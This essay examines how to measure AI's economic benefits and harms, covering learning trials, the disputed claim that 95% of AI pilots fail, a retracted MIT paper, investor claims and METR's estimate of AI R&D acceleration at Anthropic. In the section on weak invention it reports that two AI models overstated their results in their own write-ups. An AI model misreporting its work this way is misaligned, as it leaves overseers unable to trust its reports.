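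Together, these figures suggest that fraudulent plays of AI music were at most about 2.6% of all streams. Counting uploads would make the problem look far bigger, since most AI tracks have almost no listeners. Musicians still lose money if the service pays for the false plays. Deezer now labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

Much more AI output is merely poor. Measures of one worker's speed miss the time a colleague spends fixing workslop, but a firm's output figures already reflect much of this lost time, because the colleague has less time for other work. Subtracting the time spent on fixes from national productivity would therefore count much of it twice.

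Many people maintain open-source software unpaid in their spare time, and GDP doesn't fall when they lose an evening to a mistaken report. Even among Mythos Preview's carefully selected security findings, 165 of the 1,752 were wrong. The recipient has to investigate a wrong finding to learn that it can be ignored, and reports from a weaker model or a careless user would presumably waste more time.

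### Effects on learning

A student who submits a better essay but learns less may suffer a harm that takes years to appear in output. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested for this harm among 211 American undergraduates. Each had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers chose at random who was allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

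Access to AI helped on average. On the first test, which had five questions, the AI group answered 63.5% correctly, compared with 56.3% in the other group, a difference of about a third of a question. A week later, the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%. The AI group's unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. Only about 70% of students with access used AI, so the effects of using it were probably somewhat larger.

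How students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things kept some of their advantage. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who never had access. This fits the common worry about AI doing students' homework, but the evidence is thin, because only 9% of the AI users had it write for them, probably fewer than ten students, and they chose for themselves how to use it.

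The trial also didn't test whether AI leads students to study less when they control their own time, which is one of the main ways it could harm learning. Both groups had the same time available and spent about the same amount of it learning. At home, a student could have a chatbot write an essay in ten minutes and do something else for the rest of the evening. The trial therefore shows only that AI can help students learn more from a fixed period of study.

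Other trials have given mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. In a study by Autor and co-authors, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In the experiment in Argentina described earlier, less educated adults showed small gains after they lost access to AI, but they were tested only minutes later.

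There is good evidence that AI can harm learning in some settings, but not that it usually does. The result for junior lawyers is a particular concern for firms, because beginners have the most to learn and may have the most reason to let AI do the work. A firm could record faster drafting for several years before it noticed it had too few people who could check the drafts.

### Why the gains and harms resist a single total

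The gains and harms from AI fall on different people, so adding the value of discoveries to the $183 billion of consumer surplus and subtracting the harms would hide who loses. American chatbot users gain most of the surplus in the estimate, while someone in a poorer country may no longer be able to afford a phone. If the users gain $10 billion and phone buyers lose $6 billion, the net gain is $4 billion, but the phone buyers are still worse off unless somebody compensates them.

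Measuring benefits and harms in money also gives more weight to people who have more of it. A rich person may refuse $200 to give up a chatbot she rarely uses, while a poor person may accept $20 to give up one he relies on, because he needs the money. An economist can correct for this by counting a dollar to a poor person as worth more, but must then decide how much more. With the same data, one economist could find a net benefit and another a net harm because they disagree about fairness.

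Many of the outcomes have no market price either. Governments put a monetary value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safer road is worth building, and could use the same value for earlier cancer detection. It is much harder to price a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a musician's loss of income to fraud, or a student's understanding of gene editing. The musician's loss is also the fraudster's gain, so the two cancel out in a simple sum, though few people would want to count the fraudster's profit as a benefit of AI.

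Rare but severe harms can outweigh the estimated benefits. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on banks or electricity networks would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of such an attack is 0.1% a year, the expected cost is $5 billion a year, which is small compared with the estimated surplus of $183 billion. If the chance is 4%, the expected cost is $200 billion a year, which is more than the surplus.

We can't tell from past experience which of these probabilities is closer to the truth. Even if the chance were 4% a year, there would be an 85% chance of getting through four years without such an attack. Someone who averaged the harms recorded in those years would count only the small ones and conclude that the risk was minor. The problem is worse for catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, because there is no record of them.

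### What a partial account can establish

We can still put a rough minimum on some benefits. In March 2026, half of American users wanted at least $11.48 to give up AI for a month. If we count the benefit to each of them as exactly $11.48 a month and the benefit to everyone else as zero, the total is about $8 billion a year. This figure doesn't depend on the few people who asked for hundreds of dollars. It could be too high if people also exaggerated small sums, but they would have to exaggerate greatly for the true value to be close to zero.

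A benefit of at least $8 billion makes it hard to argue that chatbots are useless to the public, but it isn't enough to show that they do more good than harm, because losses from cyberattacks and higher phone prices could plausibly exceed it. If the benefit is the full $183 billion, the harms would have to be much larger to offset it. Better evidence of how much money heavy users would really accept to give up chatbots would therefore help more than another survey showing that many people use AI.

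Some decisions about AI don't require adding up all its benefits and harms. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it took less of radiologists' time. If the new method does better on both detection and time, a hospital doesn't need to weigh one against the other. It does need to consider the cost of the system and questions the trial leaves open, such as overtreatment. But it has no reason to count fraudulent music or the price of phones against the screening program, since rejecting the program would do almost nothing about either.

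We can also ask whether people could reduce a harm without losing the benefits. Deezer can refuse to pay for fraudulent streams without making chatbots worse. A teacher can let students ask AI for explanations and still have them write their essays in class. The memory shortage is harder to avoid, because the data centres that run chatbots need the chips. Cyberattacks fall in between. According to SC Media, Anthropic has said that it may block suspicious requests as they arrive, but expects this to interfere with legitimate security research and some defensive work.

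## How to check a claim that AI creates value

A manager, investor or journalist who hears that AI has saved a company millions usually can't run a trial to check, but they can ask eight questions about the claim. The early ones often take only minutes to answer, and the later ones may need some research.

1. Which AI system was it, and when? A good answer names the model and the month. A bad one says only "AI", which could mean a face-matching program or a chatbot that its developer replaced two years ago.
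2. Which step from ability to value did someone measure? In a good answer, a claim about profit rests on profit. In a bad one, it rests on the number of users or lines of code.
3. Compared with what? The best comparison is with similar people or firms that had no access at the same time, preferably because of a random draw. A weak one is with the same firm a year earlier, or with a worker's own guess, since METR's programmers felt faster while AI was slowing them down.
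4. Who is missing? A good study gives the number of people who refused, dropped out or held back tasks. A bad one collects success stories, or counts people who never tried the tool as failures.
5. Did anyone measure quality? Good evidence comes from graders who didn't know which work involved AI, or from a later result, such as whether the customer came back with the same problem. A count of finished documents is bad evidence.
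6. Which costs did they subtract? A good answer includes checking, corrections, training and fees. A bad one multiplies the hours saved by the hourly wage and stops there.
7. Who paid for the study? Ideally the funder gains nothing from the result, or outsiders can examine the data. It is a bad sign if a seller publishes only a summary of what its customers told it. For example, OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that business users say they save 40 to 60 minutes a day.
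8. Has anyone repeated it? The answer is good if a different team found something similar with different data. Fifty articles that quote the same number are still one result.

A bad answer to one question limits what a claim can support, but it doesn't make the claim false. Alibaba employed two of the people who tested its customer-service assistant, and they still reported that it hadn't reduced repeat contacts.

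### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

In August 2025 NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to work together online, published *The GenAI Divide*. The report became famous for the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots (small trials before a full launch) had brought no return. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, described how shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies fell that week. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*, was still repeating the figure in November 2026.

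The first press accounts used different standards for what counted as a return. Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilots had achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", while Kahn wrote that 95% had produced no discernible savings or profits. A pilot that cut costs slightly would fail Estrada's standard but pass Kahn's. NANDA counted a pilot as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day could therefore count as a failure, and so could one whose effect nobody had tried to measure.

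The 95% also includes companies that never ran a pilot. The podcaster Robert Wiblin points out that 80% of the companies had never piloted a custom AI tool, the kind of tool the figure describes. Out of every 100 companies, 80 didn't try, 15 tried without success, and 5 succeeded. So a quarter of the companies that tried succeeded within about six months.

The evidence behind that quarter is thin. Kahn reports 150 interviews with executives and a survey of 350 employees. The methods section of the NANDA report gives smaller numbers, with interviews at 52 organisations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders at conferences. It also lists a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. If the percentages describe the 153 leaders' companies, about 31 had run a pilot and 8 had succeeded. Even if those leaders were a random sample, which conference attendees are not, the true success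 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations, only two or three had succeeded. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, calls the headline "shaky" and complains that the report was hard to get hold of.

Another of its results doesn't fit the headline. According to Kahn, AI tools that companies bought succeeded 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves succeeded a third as often, or about 22%. No mixture of 67% and 22% can average 5%, so NANDA must have used a looser definition of success for this comparison or looked at a different set of projects.

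Wiblin goes too far in the other direction when he calls the claim "100% wrong" and says the real finding is roughly the opposite. By his own figures, three-quarters of the companies that ran pilots had not reported success. He also writes that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT, but the NANDA report says workers at over 90% of the companies did so, which could mean a few people in each.

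NANDA also had a possible motive for a gloomy result, because companies disappointed with current tools might try agents built on its protocols. Kahn found no sign that this had affected the numbers. He put more weight on the report's explanation that companies hadn't learned how to use the tools. Executives tended to blame the models instead. The report's explanation is plausible, but interviews can't settle who is right. A proper test would give similar companies the same model and help only some of them reorganise.

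The data can support only a much smaller claim, that by mid-2025 few companies in a small and unrepresentative sample had a custom AI tool whose effect their managers considered large. They can't show that the other pilots were worthless or were mistakes. Kahn cites S&P Global's finding that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots, but an abandoned pilot can still be successful, as when a company spends $20,000 to learn that a tool doesn't suit it and so avoids spending $2 million.

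### The paper on materials discovery

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, released a paper with a much more favourable result. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described an AI tool for designing materials at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, The Decoder reported.

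A more persuasive study would be hard to design. The company had apparently introduced the tool to its teams in random order, which allowed a fair comparison. The paper followed the benefit from the laboratory to finished products, and the gains shrank along the way, as they should if testing and development are bottlenecks. It also covered quality and included bad news, since most of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less. According to Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*, professors were "floored", and the paper impressed a Nobel laureate in economics. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it.

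In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper and asked for its withdrawal, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, said in the same statement that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. Acemoglu's forecast of AI's effect on the economy is among the lowest, so wishful thinking about AI probably doesn't explain why the paper succeeded with economists.

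MIT has not published its review's findings because of student privacy rules. The Wall Street Journal reported that the doubts became pressing in January 2025, when a computer scientist who knew materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of had made such gains. They couldn't resolve his questions and took them to the university.

Other readers could have asked similar questions. A company had supposedly run a randomised experiment on more than 1,000 of its scientists, using the AI available in 2022, and given detailed records of their discoveries to a second-year student working alone. Nobody in the field seemed to know about it. Many good studies promise a company anonymity to get access to its data, so the anonymity was not suspicious in itself, but it meant that nobody could check the paper without the author's help.

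The paper did well on most of the eight questions, but all the answers came from the paper itself. A checklist can help readers spot an honest study that claims too much, as in NANDA's case, but it won't protect them much against bad data unless someone else has seen the records or repeated the work. For a striking result from a single author, the eighth question should count for more than the other seven together.

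Even if the results had been genuine, they would have been little evidence about chatbots, because the tool was built for a single job. MIT's decision removes one piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. The size of the effect is as uncertain as it was before November 2024.

### What companies tell investors

Listed companies discuss their results with investors every quarter in earnings calls. These calls may be a good place to look for real gains, because executives know their own businesses and can get into legal trouble for lying about them. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 transcripts of calls held between 2000 and 2025 by 5,198 American companies. A program picked out sentences with words such as "efficiency", and a language model then judged whether each was about AI, whether it described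 productivity as rising or falling, and whether it referred to the past, present or future.

By the end of 2025, about 15% of sentences about productivity also mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of those that didn't. If the 95% share held in late 2025, about 0.75% of sentences about productivity (5% of 15%) described something AI had already done or was doing.

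Executives were also unusually positive about AI, with 95% of sentences about AI and productivity describing an increase, compared with 75% of the others. This is weak evidence that AI works, because an executive whose AI project has failed can talk about something else. The language model may also have misjudged some sentences, since "we are using AI to become more efficient" could describe the present or the future, and the study reports no comparison with human readers. But only a great many such mistakes could hide a large number of reported gains.

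Few companies give figures for AI's effects. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, by Goldman Sachs's count, a record 70% of management teams in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had discussed AI on their quarterly calls. Only 10% (about 50 companies) put a number on its effect in a specific use, and 1% (about 5) on its effect on earnings. The median gain of around 30% that the bank reported for two uses presumably comes from this small group, and companies with disappointing numbers had little reason to announce them.

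Companies sometimes back their optimism about AI with investment. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* classed almost 25% of public firms as positive about AI by the third quarter of 2025, and these firms had increased their investment much faster than others. They evidently believed what they said, although the largest of them, such as Microsoft and Nvidia, also sell AI or the equipment it needs.

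Giving a false figure for a product's current performance is different from making an optimistic forecast. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, the company told investors between 2021 and 2023 that the system removed the need for human order taking and completed more than 95% of orders without intervention.

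Presto used "intervention" to mean help from restaurant staff. In the first version of its own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a later version, people still had to enter about 70% of orders. One executive complained internally that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95% while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Before September 2022, Presto relied on another company's AI and described it as its own. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

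If Presto had answered honestly, a buyer could have exposed these claims by asking the first and third questions: whose system was it, and what would have happened to the orders without the people overseas? A restaurant might still have saved money with Presto Voice, because a worker in Manila costs less than one in California. But that saving would have come from cheaper labour, so a buyer who expected the cost to fall as AI improved would have misjudged the product.

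Prosecutors similarly allege that the shopping app Nate had an automation rate of "effectively zero" because contractors placed the orders by hand, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Other cases concern claims about the business rather than the technology. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC announced settled charges over alleged misstatements about an AI start-up's projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. The start-up had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors.

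Cases like these deter companies from inventing numbers but do little to stop vague promises. US law gives companies considerable protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, as long as they label them as forecasts and add suitable warnings. An investor should therefore give more weight to "AI cut our support costs by 8% last year" than to any statement about what AI will do.

### A worked example of net value

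Even an honest figure for time saved can be a long way from net value. Suppose an insurance company gives a chatbot to 100 people who handle claims. Each works 1,600 hours a year and costs $50 an hour. The yearly net value is:

net value = H × w × f × (s − c) × u − E − L

Here H is total staff hours (160,000) and w is the hourly cost. The table gives the other inputs. Its last column shows how much each would have to change, with the rest unchanged, to reduce the net value to zero.

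| Input | Assumed value | Net value is zero at |
|---|---|---|
| f: share of working time spent on tasks AI affects | 30% | 15% |
| s: time saved on those tasks, before checking | 25% | 17.5% |
| c: checking time, as a share of the tasks' original time | 10% | 17.5% |
| u: share of freed time put to use | 60% | 30% |
| E: yearly cost of extra errors | $60,000 | $168,000 |
| L: yearly licence fees | $48,000 | $156,000 |

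The staff spend 48,000 hours a year on the affected tasks. AI saves 12,000 of these hours, but the staff spend 4,800 hours checking its work, which leaves 7,200. They use 60% of that time productively, or 4,320 hours, which are worth $216,000. After subtracting the costs of errors and licences, the company gains $108,000.

A seller who multiplied the 12,000 hours by $50 would advertise a benefit of $600,000. A manager who relied on self-reported savings could get an even larger figure. If each person saved 50 minutes of an eight-hour day, the middle of OpenAI's range, and the manager valued all of that time at $50 an hour, the benefit would appear to be about $833,000, nearly eight times the net value.

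The time saved and the time spent checking matter most, because the company gains only from the difference between them. The whole gain would disappear if checking took ten and a half minutes per original hour of work instead of six, or if the AI saved 17.5% of the time instead of 25%. But the licence fee could more than triple before the company lost money. The fee is the only cost every buyer knows exactly, and many never measure checking time.

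Small shortfalls also add up. If AI saved 20% of the time instead of 25%, the company would still gain $36,000. If staff put 45% of the freed time to use instead of 60%, it would gain $54,000. If both happened, it would gain nothing.

The share of freed time put to use is the hardest input to estimate. It depends on whether there is more work to do and whether the next stage of the process can keep up. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that firms in its region were using AI to produce more with the same staff, which suggests that some freed time becomes output. But this is the firms' own assessment. If claims handlers spend the spare time on longer breaks, they benefit but the company doesn't, so a calculation for society would include some of the time that the company's calculation leaves out.

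The error cost, E, should also be measured against work done without AI. It is the cost of the mistakes AI causes minus the cost of the mistakes it prevents. If the prevented mistakes would have cost more, E is negative and adds to the gain.

### When the evidence is old

Good studies take a year or more to design, run and publish, and by then developers have usually replaced the model that was studied. A null result is therefore evidence only about the models in the study, in the jobs where people used them. The Danish pay records, for example, end in 2024, so they can't be used to judge what a coding agent released in late 2026 can do.

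Models are much better now than when earlier, disappointing studies were run, but that doesn't measure the gain from using a newer agent or show that it is large. Higher benchmark scores are a reason to expect a larger gain in a new trial, and to allow for a wider range of possible results until someone runs one.

It helps to separate the inputs that depend on the model from those that depend on the workplace. A better model could save more time and need less checking. It won't create more claims to process or change a rule about who can approve a refund, so old evidence about workload and approval rules stays useful until the firm reorganises. In the insurance example, a new model that saved 50% of the time on the affected tasks would raise the net value from $108,000 to $468,000, if nothing else changed. The company could test this in a few weeks by giving the new model to a randomly chosen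 half of its staff. Until it does, the extra $360,000 is a forecast and shouldn't be included in the accounts.

Favourable results also go out of date, partly because the alternative that AI is compared with improves. In early 2023, most of Noy and Zhang's control group wrote without a chatbot. Today many of them would use a free one, so a firm that pays for a better model gains only the difference between the two. Even if the paid model is far more capable than GPT-3.5, it could save less time compared with a free chatbot than GPT-3.5 saved compared with writing without one.

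## How much AI speeds up its developers' own research

AI developers can use better models than any customer can buy, because they use new models internally before releasing them, including to help build the next model. The effect of faster research on later models could let a developer widen a small lead. Hulten's theorem leaves out that effect. Under the theorem, if AI research made up 0.1% of the economy and AI halved its cost, the economic gain would be only about 0.05%.

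Suppose two developers each improve their models by 10 points a year on some scale, and one is 5 points ahead. The leader then uses its stronger model to double its pace to 20 points a year, while the other developer uses its own model to reach 15. The gap grows to 10 points after one year and 15 after two. If AI sped up both developers equally, the gap would stay at 5 points. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes predictions, based on economic models, that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

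### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had access to the company for 11 weeks from August to October. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, but didn't try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

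METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

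The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts it at about 1.7 before METR added newer internal models. With models from all developers, it falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make its later progress look faster. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but a doubling is only one of several plausible figures.

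METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

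New training methods can also speed up progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that this progress accelerated around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and began using more reinforcement learning, or training by reward. But an index based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration. Developers had not focused their training on that kind of test, so faster gains in some scores don't necessarily mean faster progress in every skill.

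Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up their research. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

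METR's only payment was free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it disclosed its possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that its judgment was biased, but readers who don't want to rely on that judgment have only the benchmark estimates of 1.1 to 2.9.

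Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In a risk report published in August, the company called the speedup from AI large but less than a doubling. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice its fastest earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

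### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic also reports a much larger number in *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff each merged eight times as much code per day into shared programs as they had before AI agents. The figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic warns that it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, published in July 2026, he made five assumptions:

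1. A line of code written with AI is worth as much as a line written without it.
2. Researchers used to spend half their time coding.
3. AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work.
4. Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research progress.
5. Code and other work combine according to a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

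Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Kwa then changed some of the assumptions. The table adds another case where coding used to take a third of researchers' time.

| Assumption changed | Research output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2.83 times |
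| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 times |
| Coding used to take a third of researchers' time | 2 times |
| Elasticity of substitution is 0.5 instead of 1 | 2.75 times |
| Elasticity of substitution is 2 instead of 1 | 2.91 times |
| AI speeds up important code less than routine code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| The same, and AI code uses 1.83 times as many lines | 1.84 to 2.08 times |

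The estimate depends heavily on the second assumption. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. If coding took less than a third of researchers' time, the estimate would fall below 2. Writing and testing code makes up about 25–35% of the work in software development generally, though AI researchers may well spend more of their time on it.

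How easily code can replace other research work makes surprisingly little difference to the estimated overall speedup. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need coding to be at least 23 times as fast, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and that would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller coding speedup could explain the eightfold increase. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen by a factor close to e², or about 7.4, which explains the post's title.

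But very low elasticities lead to absurd results. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software development. In Kwa's model, that value would mean coding had become about 270 times as fast and researchers now spent only 1.5% of their time on it. Either code and other work substitute for each other more easily at Anthropic than that estimate implies, or much of the extra code is worth less than Kwa's first assumption implies.

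There are good reasons to doubt that first assumption. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, but points out that code output at Anthropic kept rising after AI was already writing most of the code, which is hard to explain by longer code alone. AI also leads people to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. METR's staff, for example, have built things such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also write more code than their research needs because coding with AI is fun.

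Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and he considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. He notes that others at METR disagree. METR's survey of 349 technical workers gives some support to a lower figure. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. A commenter on Kwa's post similarly said that in product development, people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

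### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if Anthropic's researchers produce 2.83 times as much, its models won't improve 2.83 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If researchers work 2.83 times as fast but have no extra compute, research moves about 1.77 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

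In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers how much AI has sped up researchers from how much it has sped up progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because training compute and experiments also limit progress, and new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She therefore estimates a labour speedup of about 10, equivalent to giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day.

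In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast on average. Cotra finds the match with her estimate striking, but it is weak evidence for either number, because hers assumes that AI caused the doubling and the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold labour speedup very unlikely.

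The gap between Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and Cotra's of 10 is also hard to explain by dates alone. Kwa's estimate covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's covers all uses of AI in October. If both are right, AI's help must have grown greatly within a few months or been very large outside coding. It is at least as likely that Anthropic's progress has less than doubled, or that hiring and better training methods explain more of it than METR thinks.

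### A trial in which everyone has AI

A randomised trial could avoid some of this guesswork, but developers had become reluctant to work without AI. In a pilot published in November 2026, METR gave everyone AI and randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had up to eight hours of active work to complete the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

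People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in 8 hours, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody had to give up AI, so people who depended on it had less reason to refuse to take part. METR chose the task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that AI helped with most.

The total benefit of AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. If Opus 4.6 made someone twice as fast as working without AI, Fable 5 would make her 3.6 times as fast, but only about 1.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had slowed her down by a tenth. METR could track progress by repeating the comparison whenever a new model appears and multiplying the results, but to measure the total benefit it would still need one comparison with people working without AI.

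The task also suited AI because a computer can time the script after every change, which shows immediately whether the change helped. Anthropic runs a similar internal test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

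### Fast engineering and weak invention

Fable 5 did poorly when it had to invent a training method by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to come up with a method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

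Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are poor evidence of whether models can invent such a method themselves. Future tests will have the same problem whenever a method becomes public before testing.

Kirgis and co-authors found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from other researchers' then-unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and better models have come out since. Still, the two studies are consistent with METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers, however, described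 early signs that it soon might.

AI can speed up research even when people supply all the ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Suppose a researcher needs two days to test one of her ideas, so she tests 50 in 100 days, and 2 of them work. With AI she needs only half a day, so she tests 200 in the same time. She would have tried her best ideas first, so perhaps only 2 of the extra 150 work, but that still doubles her discoveries.

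This kind of speedup has limits. Testing four times as many ideas may take four times as much computing power, and the extra ideas will be worth less if the researcher is running out of good ones. An AI that could choose promising ideas as well as it implements them would solve the shortage of good ideas, but testing them would still take computing power.

AI can do well at some kinds of invention. For example, it wrote the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson described in November. But a computer can check a finished proof, while a new training method that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Finding out can take a long and expensive training run, so a developer with more computing power can test more of its ideas at full scale than rivals with equally good AI.

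## How AI's value changes the incentive to race

Developers have two reasons to pay for that computing power. Customers already buy AI, and whoever first builds a far more capable system may win something worth much more. Racing means developing AI faster or less carefully than a developer would if rivals weren't doing the same. Current earnings and the hope of a large prize affect racing in different ways.

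### Today's earnings and the final prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model that separates the earnings from AI already on the market from the prize for winning the race. Two developers each need W rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. They share the market earnings, b, in each round, and whoever finishes first also wins the prize, B.

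In the main example, present earnings (b) are 4 a round and the prize (B) is 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, or 25 times b, so it dominates. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and present earnings dominate. The two are equal in a race of 2,500 rounds. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of anything in the real industry.

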